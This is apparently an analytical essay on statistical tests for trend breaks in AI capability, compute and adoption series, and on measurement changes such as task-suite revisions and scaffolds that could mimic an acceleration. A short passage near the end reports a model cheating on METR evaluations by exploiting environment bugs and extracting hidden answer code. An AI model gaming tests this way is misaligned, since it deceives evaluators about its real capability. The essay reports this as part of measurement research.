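A state-space model, such as the dynamic factor model, treats progress as an unobserved level that changes over time and is reflected in the available scores. The Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kalman introduced in 1960, estimates the level by repeatedly predicting it at the next date and then correcting the prediction with the new scores. If a score is missing, the filter leaves it out of the correction.

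Suppose the current estimate is 150 points with a variance of 1, growth is 1.2 points a month, and random movement adds 0.5 to the variance each month. Two months later, a developer releases a model. The prediction is 150 + 2·1.2 = 152.4, with a variance of 2. The model's result on benchmark A corresponds to a level of 156.4, with an error variance of 2, and nobody has run it on benchmark B. The correction is

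gain = 2/(2 + 2) = 0.5

new level = 152.4 + 0.5·(156.4 − 152.4) = 154.4

new variance = (1 − 0.5)·2 = 1.

If the analyst had filled the gap for B with the predicted value of 152.4 and treated it as a real, independent score, the new level would be 153.7 with a variance of 0.67. The filled value pulls the estimate back towards the old trend and makes it look more certain, so it hides part of a possible break. Copying A's result into B would instead move the level away from the old trend, to 155.1.

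If B had a real score, corresponding to 155.4, the errors of the two scores would share the model's own deviation. With an error correlation of 0.6, the variance would fall only from 1 to 0.89. The filter has to account for this correlation, because treating the errors as independent would again give a variance of 0.67.

Break detection uses the difference between each score and the filter's prediction. Here the difference is 4 and its variance is 2 + 2 = 4, so the score is two standard deviations above the prediction. The filter's predictions become less certain as the time between releases grows, so after a gap of six months instead of two, the same difference would be only 1.6 standard deviations.

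The filter's predictions, like others, adapt to a lasting shift. With a gain of 0.5, the filter immediately adjusts its estimate by half the difference between the predicted and observed scores. An analyst looking for a slope change can run the filter twice, with and without a change at the candidate date, and compare how probable the available scores are under each version. The analyst still has to estimate the growth rate and variances from the data, and a dozen releases are too few to do this well.

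*Change-point detection for high-dimensional time series with missing data* (Xie, Huang and Willett, 2012) takes a similar approach to data such as video and network traffic. It assumes that the values lie close to a surface with few dimensions, which may move slowly. At each date, the method measures how far the observed values are from the current estimate of the surface, then updates the estimate, giving less weight to older data. A sudden increase in the distance signals a break. A one-factor model of benchmarks is the simplest case, in which the surface is a straight line. But the method has to learn the surface as the data arrive, and the paper illustrates this after 250 and 1,150 observations, far more than any AI series has.

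### MissInspect

For finished records, Follain, Wang and Samworth (2021), in *High-dimensional changepoint estimation with heterogeneous missingness*, adapted the inspect method to incomplete data. Their version, MissInspect, calculates each contrast from the observed values alone:

z = √(L·R/(L + R)) · (average after − average before)/σ.

MissInspect calculates a contrast for each series by multiplying the difference between its mean scores before and after a candidate date by √(LR/(L + R)), where L is the number of observed scores up to that date and R is the number after it. For a break after the ninth of 13 releases, the square root is 1.66 for a series with every score and 1.10 for a series with scores for only three of the first nine models and two of the last four. If both shift by 1.2 standard deviations, their expected contrasts are 2.0 and 1.3. When a series has no scores on one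 side of the date, MissInspect sets its contrast to zero, so a benchmark introduced after the break or retired before it adds no evidence of the break.

The method then looks for a single set of weights that makes the weighted contrasts over all dates as large as possible, after subtracting a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute weights. The penalty sets the weights of series with weak evidence of a break to zero. The original inspect method shrinks every entry of the table separately, which works less well here because gaps disturb the proportions between series. MissInspect uses the weights to date the break as inspect does, taking the middle date if several neighbouring dates tie.

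Follain and colleagues assume that each series j has its own observation rate qⱼ, the chance that it has a value on any given date. They prove that the difficulty of dating the break depends on

q₁θ₁² + q₂θ₂² + … + q_pθ_p²,

where θⱼ is the shift in series j. A shift of 2 in a benchmark that testers run on a quarter of models therefore counts as much as a shift of 1 in a benchmark they run on every model. Gaps in series that don't shift do almost no harm. The ideal weight for each series is proportional to θⱼ√qⱼ.

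In simulations, Follain and colleagues compared MissInspect with filling the gaps first and then running inspect. The filling method, softImpute, estimates missing values from patterns in the rest of the table. With 2,000 series, 1,200 dates and a fixed total shift (the squared shifts added up to 9), the average errors in the break date were:

| Average share observed | Series that shift | MissInspect | Fill, then inspect |
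|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 13.0 | 247.1 |
| 10% | 2,000 | 58.5 | 384.6 |
| 50% | 3 | 0.7 | 4.0 |
| 50% | 2,000 | 1.6 | 46.6 |

They had first tried a different filling method, which replaced missing values with each series' average before or after the estimated break, re-estimated the break, and repeated both steps. It performed poorly because the filled values reinforced whatever break date the method started with.

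Several incomplete series can date a break more precisely than any one of them. Suppose a break comes in month 5, and one series has values in months 2 and 7 while another has values in months 4 and 8. The first series places the break between months 2 and 7 and the second between months 4 and 8, so together they place it between months 4 and 7. Follain and colleagues' real example benefits from this because its 7,369 carbon measurements, from 16 ocean-floor cores, cover 6,295 different times, so two cores seldom share a date. The strongest break was 6.13 million years ago, which earlier research had identified as a time of rapid change in ocean currents. AI benchmark scores are staggered much less, because one release adds values to many series on the same day and all of them then stay empty until the next release. Revenue reports and adoption surveys come on other dates, so they could narrow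 the interval if those series broke at the same time.

The theory also assumes that noise is independent across series and that gaps are independent of the data. For correlated series, the ideal weights also depend on Σ⁻¹. MissInspect detects level shifts, so an analyst with rising series would need to replace its contrast with a slope contrast, calculated for each series only from the dates on which it has a value.

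### Gaps that depend on capability

In AI data, whether a score is missing is often related to what it would have been. Testers stop running strong models on easy tests and don't run weak models on hard ones. Suppose a weak model would score 80% on an easy test and 10% on a hard one, and a strong model would score 98% and 50%. If testers run the weak model only on the easy test and the strong one only on the hard test, the average available score falls from 80% to 50%, even though the strong model is better on both tests.

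The ECI avoids this by estimating benchmark difficulty along with model capability. Epoch AI's *Overview* explains that the index estimates the relative difficulty of benchmarks from models that were tested on more than one. These models link old benchmarks to new ones. If there are few of them, an error in their scores can shift the capability estimates of every later model up or down together.

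Leaving out an easy test usually loses little information, because scores near 100% measure capability imprecisely. For example, the formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives an expected ARC-AGI score of 99.1% for a model at 168 on the ECI and 99.8% for one at 174. Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its adjusted scores lie between 10% and 90%, but then uses all its scores.

This reasoning depends on the fitted curve being right. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that Claude Opus 4.6's 98% success rate on 82 tasks of up to four minutes adds almost no information about its time horizon. But METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) shows that failures on easy tasks can change the estimate a lot. When METR counted all the model's results on tasks shorter than 15 minutes as successes, the model's estimated horizon fell from 12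 hours to 9. METR's curve assumes almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there make the whole curve shallower and push its 50% point towards longer tasks. The suite had no tasks over 30 hours, so it had no scores at those lengths to correct the curve.

Whether a gap causes bias depends on why the score is missing. A method that fits all the available scores together can still give a fair estimate if a tester skips an easy test because the model has already done well on similar ones, but not if a developer withholds a score because it is low. For example, suppose four benchmarks each measure a model's capability with an independent error of 4 ECI points, and the developer publishes only the best two results. Their average will be about 2.7 points too high. If all developers began doing this at the same time, the published scores would show a level shift without any progress.

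Some models are missing. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated only 14 of 33 models on its revised task suite. Some of the others were no longer available, some needed different tools, and some had been too far from the frontier to affect the trend. These omissions are reasonable for a series of records, but they would distort an average of all models. Epoch AI similarly says, in a comment on its *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, that it prioritises frontier models and that its coverage of smaller ones is "spottier". Strong models can be missing too. In the summer of 2026, METR listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a time horizon.

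### Time horizons predicted from benchmarks

Such gaps can be filled with horizons predicted from benchmark scores, which are usually available sooner. One forecaster tried this in February 2026, before METR had published results for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. The forecaster added four recent benchmarks to the ECI data and re-estimated capability using ten benchmarks of agentic tasks or difficult reasoning. The forecaster then fit a line relating capability to the log horizon for eight models that METR had already measured, and used it to predict horizons for the new models.

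Opus had four usable scores and Codex had three. They shared only one benchmark, on which Codex led 65% to 63%. The prediction nevertheless put Opus far ahead, largely because of its high score on a single benchmark, ARC-AGI-2. Google then released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a long list of results, which made ARC-AGI-2 look easier and another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, look harder. The revised estimates put Codex slightly ahead of Opus, although neither model had taken a new test.

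METR's measurements, after a correction in March, were about 12 hours for Opus and 5.8 hours for Codex, so the revision had moved the prediction in the wrong direction. Opus's measured horizon was also sensitive to the choice of tasks, falling to 7 hours and 11 minutes when METR left out the publicly available ones.

A better prediction still wouldn't provide independent evidence of a break. If the analyst calculates the log horizon as a + b·C, where C is capability, its residual is b times the residual of C. The two series then have a residual correlation of 1, so they count as only one independent series. Claude Fable 5.2 was 6 points above the ECI trend. At 5 points per doubling, its predicted horizon would be 2.3 times the old trend's value, but treating this as a second alarm would count the same score twice.

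A measured horizon adds information because it can differ from the one benchmarks predict. In Ho and colleagues' data, capability explained 85% of the variance in log horizons, and predicted horizons omit the other 15%. Mixing predicted and measured values in one series therefore understates the scatter, which makes any break look more significant than it is.

Predictions of this kind also assume that the old relationship between scores and horizons still holds. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that extending METR's series with ECI scores greatly overstates the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. Naam cites OpenAI's internal data, in which the length of task completed with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than such extrapolations imply. Real work differs from METR's test tasks, so these data don't show that a measured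 METR horizon would have slowed. But if it had slowed, horizons predicted from the ECI would have kept rising.

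## Breaks that reach compute, capability and adoption at different times

The tests so far mostly assume that a break reaches every affected series on the same date, but a change in AI progress could arrive in stages. Companies might first spend more on computing, then release better models some quarters later, and see revenue and use rise later still. A test that applies a single date to every series would then mix observations from before and after the break in some of them.

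### Three series, two quarters apart

Suppose compute shifted up six quarters ago, capability four quarters ago and adoption two quarters ago, each by one standard deviation. Assume also that the residuals are independent and the old trends are known. A directed test that places all three breaks six quarters ago sums 18 residuals, six from each series. The expected sum is 6 + 4 + 2 = 12 and its standard deviation is √18, so the expected sum is 2.8 standard deviations above zero. An analyst who knew the lags would leave out the six residuals from before the later breaks. The expected sum would still be 12, but its standard deviation would fall to √12, so it would be 3.5 standard deviations above zero.

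At the one-sided 5% level, the same-date test has 88% power and the test with the correct lags has 97%. The same-date test loses more power early on. Two quarters after the compute break, before the other series have shifted, it has 20% power, while a test on compute alone has 41%.

Correlation between the series' residuals makes the loss of power from assuming a single break date much larger. If residuals from the same quarter have a correlation of 0.6, the same-date test on all six quarters has only 60% power. A test that uses the correct lags and weights the series by Σ⁻¹, the inverse of the residual covariance matrix, has 95% power. This is because series that break at different times move apart for a while, and subtracting one from another cancels their shared noise.

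An analyst who doesn't know the lags can try several. Allowing capability and adoption each to follow compute by zero to four quarters gives 5 × 5 = 25 alignments. If the analyst picks the best of them and compares it with the ordinary threshold of 1.645, the chance of a false alarm is about 14% instead of 5%. It would be 72% if the alignments were independent, but they share most of their data. Here is the approximate power once the threshold allows for the search:

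| Test | Threshold | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Correct lags known | 1.64 | 97% |
| All breaks on one date | 1.64 | 88% |
| 25 alignments, threshold allowing for their overlap | 2.2 | 94% |
| 25 alignments, each tested at 0.2% | 2.88 | 81% |

Searching over lags is worthwhile here, but only with a threshold that accounts for the overlap. The simpler correction, which divides the 5% by 25, does worse than ignoring the lags. These figures also assume that the date of the compute break is known. Ten candidate dates would give 250 combinations, and allowing capability and adoption to lead compute as well as follow it would raise the number to 810.

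For slope changes, the series that breaks first matters most, because evidence of the change grows roughly as the cube of the time since the break. If all three slopes change equally, then after six quarters compute accounts for 72% of the total noncentrality, capability for 24% and adoption for 4%. Adoption data can hardly confirm or contradict the other two series by then.

### Fixing the order in advance

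An analyst may know the order of the breaks but not the lags between them. *Estimating and Testing Structural Changes in Multivariate Regressions* (Qu and Perron, 2007) introduced a model for this case, called locally ordered breaks. Each break belongs to a different equation in a system, and the breaks are too close together to treat separately but don't fall on the same date. Casini and Perron stress that the order has to come from prior knowledge. The analyst then estimates all the dates together by maximum likelihood, considering only dates in the assumed order.

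Assuming that compute breaks before capability can make the estimated break dates more precise. Suppose separate estimates make the compute break equally likely to fall in quarter 8, 9 or 10, and the capability break equally likely to fall in quarter 9, 10 or 11. If the errors are independent, there are nine equally likely pairs of dates. Requiring compute to break first rules out three of them and raises the chance that it broke in quarter 8 from a third to a half. The resulting dates are not evidence that compute broke first, because the analyst assumed that order.

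It makes sense to test whether the breaks share a date before assuming they came in a particular order. Oka and Perron's test for a common date excludes trend lines that join at the break. *Inference methods for locally ordered and common breaks in multiple regressions* (Li, 2013) provides a similar test for these trends and a method for estimating ordered breaks in them.

Li also simulated pairs of ordered breaks 6 to 15 observations apart in records of 200 observations. Joint 90% confidence intervals contained the true dates 85% to 93% of the time. Li and Perron (2017), in *Inference on locally ordered breaks in multiple regressions*, found that these intervals were narrower than intervals calculated for each equation separately. When the gap between breaks was about 10% of the record, they also had better coverage than intervals from a method for widely separated breaks.

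A lag of two quarters is 10% of a five-year quarterly record, but it contains only two observations. The theory assumes that the number of observations between the breaks grows as the record gets longer. Li's basic method also requires more observations between the breaks than parameters estimated in each regime. With just an intercept and a slope, that would rule out lags of one or two quarters.

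### A change that spreads from one series to the next

For live monitoring, Raghavan and Veeravalli (2008), in *Quickest Change Detection of a Markov Process Across a Sensor Array*, model a disturbance that passes along a line of sensors, such as a pollutant drifting past them. The analyst has to specify much more than the order:

- the chance that a change starts in any given period
- the chance, in each period, that it passes from one sensor to the next
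- the distribution of the data before and after the change.

Given these, the method calculates the probability that no change has started and signals when that probability is low enough.

Suppose that a break has a 5% chance of starting in compute each quarter. Once it starts, it has a one-in-three chance of reaching capability in that quarter and in each later quarter until it does, so the average lag is two quarters. A break raises each series it reaches by one standard deviation. If compute is two standard deviations above trend and capability is exactly on trend for two quarters in a row, the probability that a break has started rises to 17% after the first quarter and 50% after the second. Assuming that both series break at once would give 13% and 36%, because capability staying on trend would then be stronger evidence against a break.

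In one of Raghavan and Veeravalli's simulations, with two sensors and an average lag of nine observations, their test cut the detection delay by at least four observations at a false-alarm probability of about 1 in 1,000. The gain over a test that assumes a simultaneous change increased with the lag. But when changes were rare and spread slowly, the test was little better than using the first sensor alone, because an alarm usually came before the second sensor provided useful data. Adoption data would likewise be of little use for early warning if adoption followed compute by several years.

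The fixed order is the main obstacle to using this model for AI. The model has no state in which capability has changed but compute has not, so a better training method that needed no extra compute would look less like a break than it should.

### Grouping series by their latest break

In *Most recent changepoint detection in Panel data*, Bardwell, Eckley and colleagues (2016) estimate when each series last broke, without assuming an order or a lag between the series. For each series, their method calculates how well each possible date for the latest break fits the data, and how well no break fits. It then looks for a small set of dates that suits all the series, and assigns each series to the date that fits it best. Earlier breaks can differ from series to series.

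The analyst has to choose what can change at a break (the level or the whole trend line), estimate the noise variance, and set a penalty for each break. A second penalty discourages splitting the series into many groups. For N series, n dates and K groups, it is

N·log₂K + K·log₂n.

With three series and 20 quarters, splitting the series from one group into two adds 7.3 to the penalty, and splitting them into three adds another 6.1. Suppose compute, capability and adoption shift after quarters 8, 10 and 12. Giving each series its own date, rather than putting all the breaks after quarter 10, improves the expected fit by 3.2 times the square of the shift in standard deviations. The shifts would therefore have to be about two standard deviations for the method to separate the three dates. With smaller shifts, it would tend to report one shared break.

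Bardwell and colleagues tested the method on 100 simulated series of 500 observations, in which the most recent breaks fell on five different dates. It detected 93% of the breaks, compared with 78% when they analysed each series alone, and its average dating error fell from 1.38 observations to 0.04. But the five dates were at least 20 observations apart, so the simulations don't show whether the method can separate breaks two observations apart.

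Autocorrelation also removed the advantage. When 40% of each deviation carried over to the next observation, the method detected 21% of the breaks, while separate analyses detected 36%. Bardwell and colleagues had left the penalties at values meant for independent noise, and they suggest that higher ones might help. AI series are often autocorrelated, so an analyst would need to adjust the penalties by simulation before using the method.

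### What came first in AI?

The recent record doesn't show a clear sequence from compute to capability to adoption. Worldwide additions of AI computing capacity surged in 2023 and then grew more slowly, while the ECI's growth accelerated in 2024. The 2023 surge could have caused that acceleration if capability follows compute by about a year, but if there is no lag, capability sped up just as the growth of compute slowed. Both readings fit the data, so an analyst needs to know the lag to choose between them.

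The next candidate break is the faster improvement that METR measured in Anthropic's models from October 2025. Worldwide computing capacity had grown at a roughly steady rate since 2024, so no break in that series preceded the faster improvement. However, Anthropic's own computing supply may have followed a different path, which a worldwide total would not show.

Training compute for individual models is an even clearer exception, because it can fall while capability rises. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released about six months earlier. Epoch attributed this to OpenAI's focus on post-training, which refines a model after its initial training on large amounts of text, and its use of a smaller model.

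A directed test that looks for a rise in both compute and capability can miss a break that reaches them at different times. If capability is two standard deviations above trend and compute is one below, capability alone passes the one-sided 5% threshold. The average of the two is only 0.7 of its own standard deviations above trend, too low for the directed test to detect the break.

The figure for one final training run leaves out the compute a developer uses for experiments, for generating training data and for models it never releases, so GPT-5 doesn't show that compute has stopped mattering. The result depends on which input series the analyst chooses, and the analyst should choose it before looking at the dates.

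Spending on data centers is a broader input measure, but its timing is hard to interpret. Cloud companies report capital spending every quarter, and the totals include land, buildings and equipment that may not run any AI for some time. Companies announce their plans even earlier. The measured lag therefore depends on whether an analyst dates the expansion to the announcement, the payment or the first use of the chips.

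AI lab revenue is a poor series for dating trend breaks because labs disclose figures at irregular intervals. If a lab discloses its annualized revenue in January and not again until July, growth could have changed at any point in between.

### The reworded Census question

Adoption seems easier to date because the US Census Bureau surveys firms every two weeks, but the Bureau reworded its question about AI in November 2025. The old version asked whether a business used AI in producing goods or services, and the new one asks about use in any business function. More firms can answer yes to the broader question even if none has changed how it uses AI.

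As an invented example, suppose 10% of firms would say yes to the old question and 16% to the new one in the same week. This is a jump of 0.54 on the logit scale. If adoption had been growing by 0.1 a quarter on that scale, the new wording alone would add the equivalent of more than five quarters of growth. The wording changed one month after the start of the acceleration that METR measured, so an analyst who joined the two versions into one series would find a false break in adoption almost immediately after the break in capability.

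The simplest remedy is to allow a level shift at the date the question was reworded and test only for a change of slope. This makes a real jump in adoption at that date undetectable. It also weakens the slope test when the new question has a short history. If a fifth of the record comes after the rewording, allowing for the level shift cuts the noncentrality of a slope change on the same date by about half. This reduction disappears once the periods before and after the rewording are equally long.

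The slopes may not be comparable either. If AI spreads faster in office work than in production, the broader question would produce a steeper trend even if adoption had not accelerated. Asking some firms both questions for several months would let an analyst estimate the differences in level and slope directly.

### When the order comes from the reporting schedule

A series with frequent observations tends to signal first, even if every series broke on the same day. The CUSUM for one series described earlier takes 6.4 observations on average to detect a shift of one standard deviation. The delay in calendar time therefore depends on how often observations arrive:

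| Series | Time between observations | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| Firm survey | 2 weeks | 3 months |
| ECI records | 53 days | 11 months |
| Data-center spending | one quarter | 19 months |

Adoption would seem to break first, then capability, then spending, the reverse of the expected order. The delay for the survey is optimistic, because answers two weeks apart are unlikely to have independent errors, but doubling it would leave the same problem.

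An analyst can reduce the problem by averaging the frequent series over quarters and comparing estimated break dates, with their confidence intervals, instead of alarm dates. Averaging doesn't correct dates that are wrong in the data. Databases usually list a model's training compute under its release date, the same date as its benchmark scores, although the developer used that compute months earlier. Any lag between training a model and releasing it therefore disappears from the data, and a test will tend to find that compute and capability moved together.

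### How many episodes a lag needs

Suppose careful dating showed that capability broke two quarters after compute in one episode and four quarters after in another. The average lag would be three quarters, but with only two episodes, its 95% confidence interval would run from about −10 to +16 quarters. That range includes capability breaking more than two years before compute. A single episode gives no estimate of how much the lag varies.

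Narrowing the interval to one quarter on either side of the average would take about 11 episodes with this much variation. The calculation also assumes that the break dates are exact and that the same process produces every lag, and neither assumption is safe in AI. The ECI and time-horizon breaks of 2024 have best-fitting dates six months apart, yet the data don't reject a common date. The process can also change, as with GPT-5, because a shift from larger training runs to more post-training may alter or remove the lag.

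## The 2024 acceleration and the measurement changes that could imitate it

The ECI and the time horizon both began to rise faster in 2024, on dates close enough that the two changes may be one break. This is the best-documented joint break in AI progress. Progress may really have sped up, but the cause could also be a common-mode artifact, a change in measurement or method that moves several series at once without a matching change in AI progress. Adding more series does not help rule out an artifact that affects them too.

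### Four measures and eight curves

In April 2026, Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of the time horizon, and two measures it built from detailed test results. One of these was an index of mathematics benchmarks, including FrontierMath and practice versions of the AIME competition. The other came from WeirdML V2, in which models write machine-learning code.

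Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure. The simplest was a straight line, which means steady progress. Another used separate lines for reasoning models and the rest. A third allowed one change of slope if the data supported it. The other five accelerate smoothly, and the fastest of them, a hyperbola, reaches infinity at a finite date.

Epoch compared the curves by expanding-window cross-validation, which tests how well a curve predicts data it hasn't seen. For the ECI, Epoch first fitted each curve to the scores up to June 2024 and predicted the later ones. It then added one more score to the fitting data, refitted and predicted again, and repeated this to the end of the record. It judged the curves mainly by their error on releases in the six months after each cut-off.

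For the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best overall. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. But several smoothly accelerating curves also predicted well, and Epoch concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate. The evidence for an acceleration is therefore stronger than the evidence for a sharp break.

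The three measures that agree also overlap, because FrontierMath counts towards both the ECI and the mathematics index, and the same strong models set records on all three. Epoch adds that they concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Developers can train models on such tasks by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results, so progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

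WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best. Epoch offers two possible reasons. Models get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setup that recent training has not focused on. The benchmark also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it has little power to detect a break.

A negative result from one short series is only weak evidence against an acceleration. For a rough calculation, suppose a series has a record every three months for two and a half years, with a scatter of 3 points, and after the first year it grows 7 points a year faster. A one-sided 5% test for a break at that date would detect the change 43% of the time. A negative result should therefore lower a 50% prior probability of such an acceleration only to 37%.

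### An argument that both series share a distortion

In 2026 a critic of both measures argued that the ECI and the time horizon may have bent together without any acceleration. The argument has three premises:

1. Newer benchmarks discriminate more sharply between models than older ones do.
2. METR's task suite joins short tasks, which discriminate weakly, to long tasks, which discriminate sharply.
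3. The frontier moved from the first kind of test to the second at around the same time in both series, near 2024.

Discrimination, the α in the ECI's equation, is how steeply scores rise with capability. If all three premises hold, steady progress could look like an acceleration in both series, so their agreement would not confirm that progress had sped up. The critic calls the evidence far from conclusive.

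### Sharper benchmarks

The critic found that benchmarks released since 2024 have an average α about 1.5 times that of older ones. Many of the new benchmarks test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, areas that suit reasoning models.

A benchmark with a higher α doesn't by itself make the ECI rise faster. If capability grows by one unit a year, the log-odds of a score rise by 1 a year on a benchmark with an α of 1 and by 1.5 on a benchmark with an α of 1.5. The index adjusts for α, so the estimated growth is the same on both. A false acceleration requires a further error, and two are plausible.

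First, the estimated α could be wrong. Epoch's fit includes a penalty that shrinks the α values, and when the critic removed it, the ratio of α on new benchmarks to α on old ones rose from 1.5 to about 2. If 2 is right, growth measured on the newer benchmarks is overstated by a factor of 2/1.5, or about 1.33. Correcting for this would reduce the ECI's 1.85-fold acceleration to about 1.4-fold. But estimates without the penalty are noisier, so 2 is not necessarily the better figure.

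The second is that the mix of skills could have changed. Suppose reasoning improves by 20 points a year and everything else by 8, both at a steady pace. If reasoning makes up 20% of the older tests and 60% of the newer ones, the index grows by

0.2·20 + 0.8·8 = 10.4 points a year at first

0.6·20 + 0.4·8 = 15.2 points a year later.

This looks like a 1.5-fold acceleration although neither skill has sped up.

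When a reader asked what evidence would settle the matter, the critic conceded that the acceleration would probably still appear with a different S-shaped curve, and would probably weaken only mildly if the index scored each model on benchmarks older than the model. The critic also granted that advanced work may depend more on reasoning, in which case a growing weight on reasoning would be appropriate. The dispute would then be partly about what "AI progress" means.

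To test the skill-mix explanation, an analyst could group benchmarks by how much multi-step reasoning they need, build an index for each group, and combine the indexes with fixed weights. If a changing mix of skills caused the bend, the group indexes and the combined index would all stay straight. If progress accelerated, at least one group's index would steepen.

A deeper objection is that the ECI assumes the same basic S-shape for every benchmark. If the true shape changes gradually from easy benchmarks to hard ones, the scale could stretch, and the available scores are too sparse to rule this out. Simulations could show how different the shapes would have to be to produce a 1.85-fold bend. If small differences were enough, the acceleration would be doubtful. The objection would be much weaker if only shapes unlike any real benchmark's could produce the bend.

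### Short and long tasks in one suite

METR's current suite contains 66 short tasks, known as software atomic actions, and 162 longer ones. The critic argues that a long task discriminates more sharply because all of its steps must succeed. For example, if the success rate on each step rises from 97% to 98%, the success rate on a 30-step task rises from 40% to 55%. But METR's curve uses log-odds, and on that scale the long task gains only 1.4 times as much as a single step.

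METR's data provide some evidence for the premise. The fitted curves predict more success on very short tasks than models achieve. The log horizon also rises almost linearly with the share of tasks a model completes, except for a bend at about 25%, close to where the short tasks run out. That share starts to rise faster over time at around the same 25% level.

The best reply is a check by METR (2026), which found that dropping the short tasks changed horizons by less than 10%. Even if dropping them lowered the first horizon in a two-year record by 10% and raised the last by 10%, the growth rate would change by only about 5%, compared with the 43% acceleration in Epoch's horizon data. But METR mainly analyzed recent models, and the premise is mostly about older ones whose horizons were near the join.

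The nearly flat stretch that Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes also bears on this premise. In METR's data, growth sped up at longer horizons, even though the flat stretch implies that it should slow once the horizon passes 30 minutes. The horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, doubling every 174 days. It then reached 214 minutes with GPT-5 in August 2025, doubling every 89 days. Three models can't establish a trend, but correcting for the flat stretch would make this acceleration larger.

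A direct test would be to fit METR's curve with separate slopes for short and long tasks and recompute every horizon, including those of the GPT-4 era. If the bend disappeared, the premise would be right.

### Did both changes come in 2024?

The premise about timing is the hardest to test. Many new reasoning benchmarks appeared from 2024 on, as did reasoning models. But people write harder tests when new models make the old ones too easy, so the new benchmarks and models would have appeared close together whether or not the benchmarks distorted the trend.

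In the horizon series, GPT-4 was probably already near the end of the short tasks in early 2023. An updated version from November 2023 had a horizon of only 3.6 minutes on METR's current suite, so the first clear gain came in 2024. A bend caused by the join could therefore appear in 2024 even if the frontier reached the join a year earlier.

WeirdML V2 fits the critic's account, under which a single benchmark with fairly low discrimination should show no bend, but it fits both of Epoch's explanations equally well. The critic's argument is a good reason to discount the agreement between the ECI and the horizon, but the replies make it unlikely that the distortion explains the whole acceleration.

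### A new task suite and a corrected formula

In January 2026, METR replaced its suite of 170 tasks with one of 228. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which raised the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, so growth looked 26% faster although no model had changed.

The revision lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. If an analyst used the old suite for earlier models and the new one from GPT-5 onward, the switch alone would add 0.63 doublings to the series, more than three months' growth at the old rate.

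The 2024 acceleration appears on both the old suite and the new one, so the new suite did not create it. The doubling time since 2024 is 109 days on the old suite and 89 days on the new one. On both suites, the growth rate since 2024 is about 1.5 times the rate since 2023.

The longer record is less reliable because METR did not retest any model from before 2023. Its full series therefore joins old-suite horizons for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 to new-suite horizons for later models. METR reports that the joined trend is slightly less straight than the old one. The horizon's October 2024 break date depends heavily on GPT-2 and GPT-3, so the join may have affected it.

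In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fits. A penalty term had made the curves too shallow, which tends to lower the horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones. Removing the penalty cut recent horizons by up to 20%, equivalent to about six weeks of growth. Errors of this kind matter for break tests because they grow along the series, but this one was small, at about a third of a doubling out of nearly eight since GPT-4.

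The suite's upper limit is a bigger problem. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called the new suite nearly saturated. METR had measured human completion times for only five of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the others. The longest recorded times are probably overestimates on average, because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. METR's rough correction for this lowers the horizons of the latest models by about 30%, with a plausible range from 0% to 60%, but hardly affects models before Claude Opus 4.5.

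This error can't explain a bend in 2024, but it could exaggerate one that began in late 2025, when METR's report on Anthropic found another acceleration. One of the horizon's lead authors warned that many people overstate the precision of these measurements (METR, 2026).

The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues raises the limit by adding much longer tasks, but it also introduces another join between old and new measurements. It came eleven days after Claude Fable 5.2 set its unusually high record on the ECI, so an analyst who simply connected the old and new horizons could find a break in both series at that point that came partly from the new tasks.

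### Eleven hours or 270

The way testers treat cheating can matter more than any of these revisions. METR (2026) counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods that the task forbids. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

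| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not stated |

The first and last figures differ by about 4.6 doublings, or 20 months of growth at METR's rate since 2023. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It based its judgment that Sol was not far beyond other leading models partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Relying on the trend is sensible in a risk assessment, but it would be circular in a test for a break in that trend.

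Cheating becomes a common-mode artifact if models learn it in training and use it on many automatically graded tests. The ECI, the horizon and a coding index could then all rise together, depending on how carefully each tester checked for cheating.

Testers also change the scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and manages its work. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark with the standard scaffold and 99.9% with a scaffold specific to the model's provider. If many testers adopted better scaffolds in the same few months, scores would jump across benchmarks even without a new model.

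METR changed its testing software along with its task suite. When it ran the old tasks on both the old and new software, GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes on the old software to 6.0 on the new, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. Growth between those two models would look 28% faster on the new software. But the horizons of OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4.5 fell slightly, so the changes don't all steepen the trend. On the new tasks, the three models METR compared had almost the same horizons on both versions.

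Larger inference budgets, which let a model generate more text or make more attempts before it answers, are harder to classify. METR sets a limit on tokens (the units of text a model processes) and checks whether it was high enough. A higher limit can raise scores on many tests at once. Epoch notes that developers began using more computing power at inference in the same months they introduced reasoning models and heavier reinforcement learning. The resulting gain is progress if the question is what AI can do at any cost, but an analyst who wants to know what AI can do for a given cost should compare models at a fixed budget.

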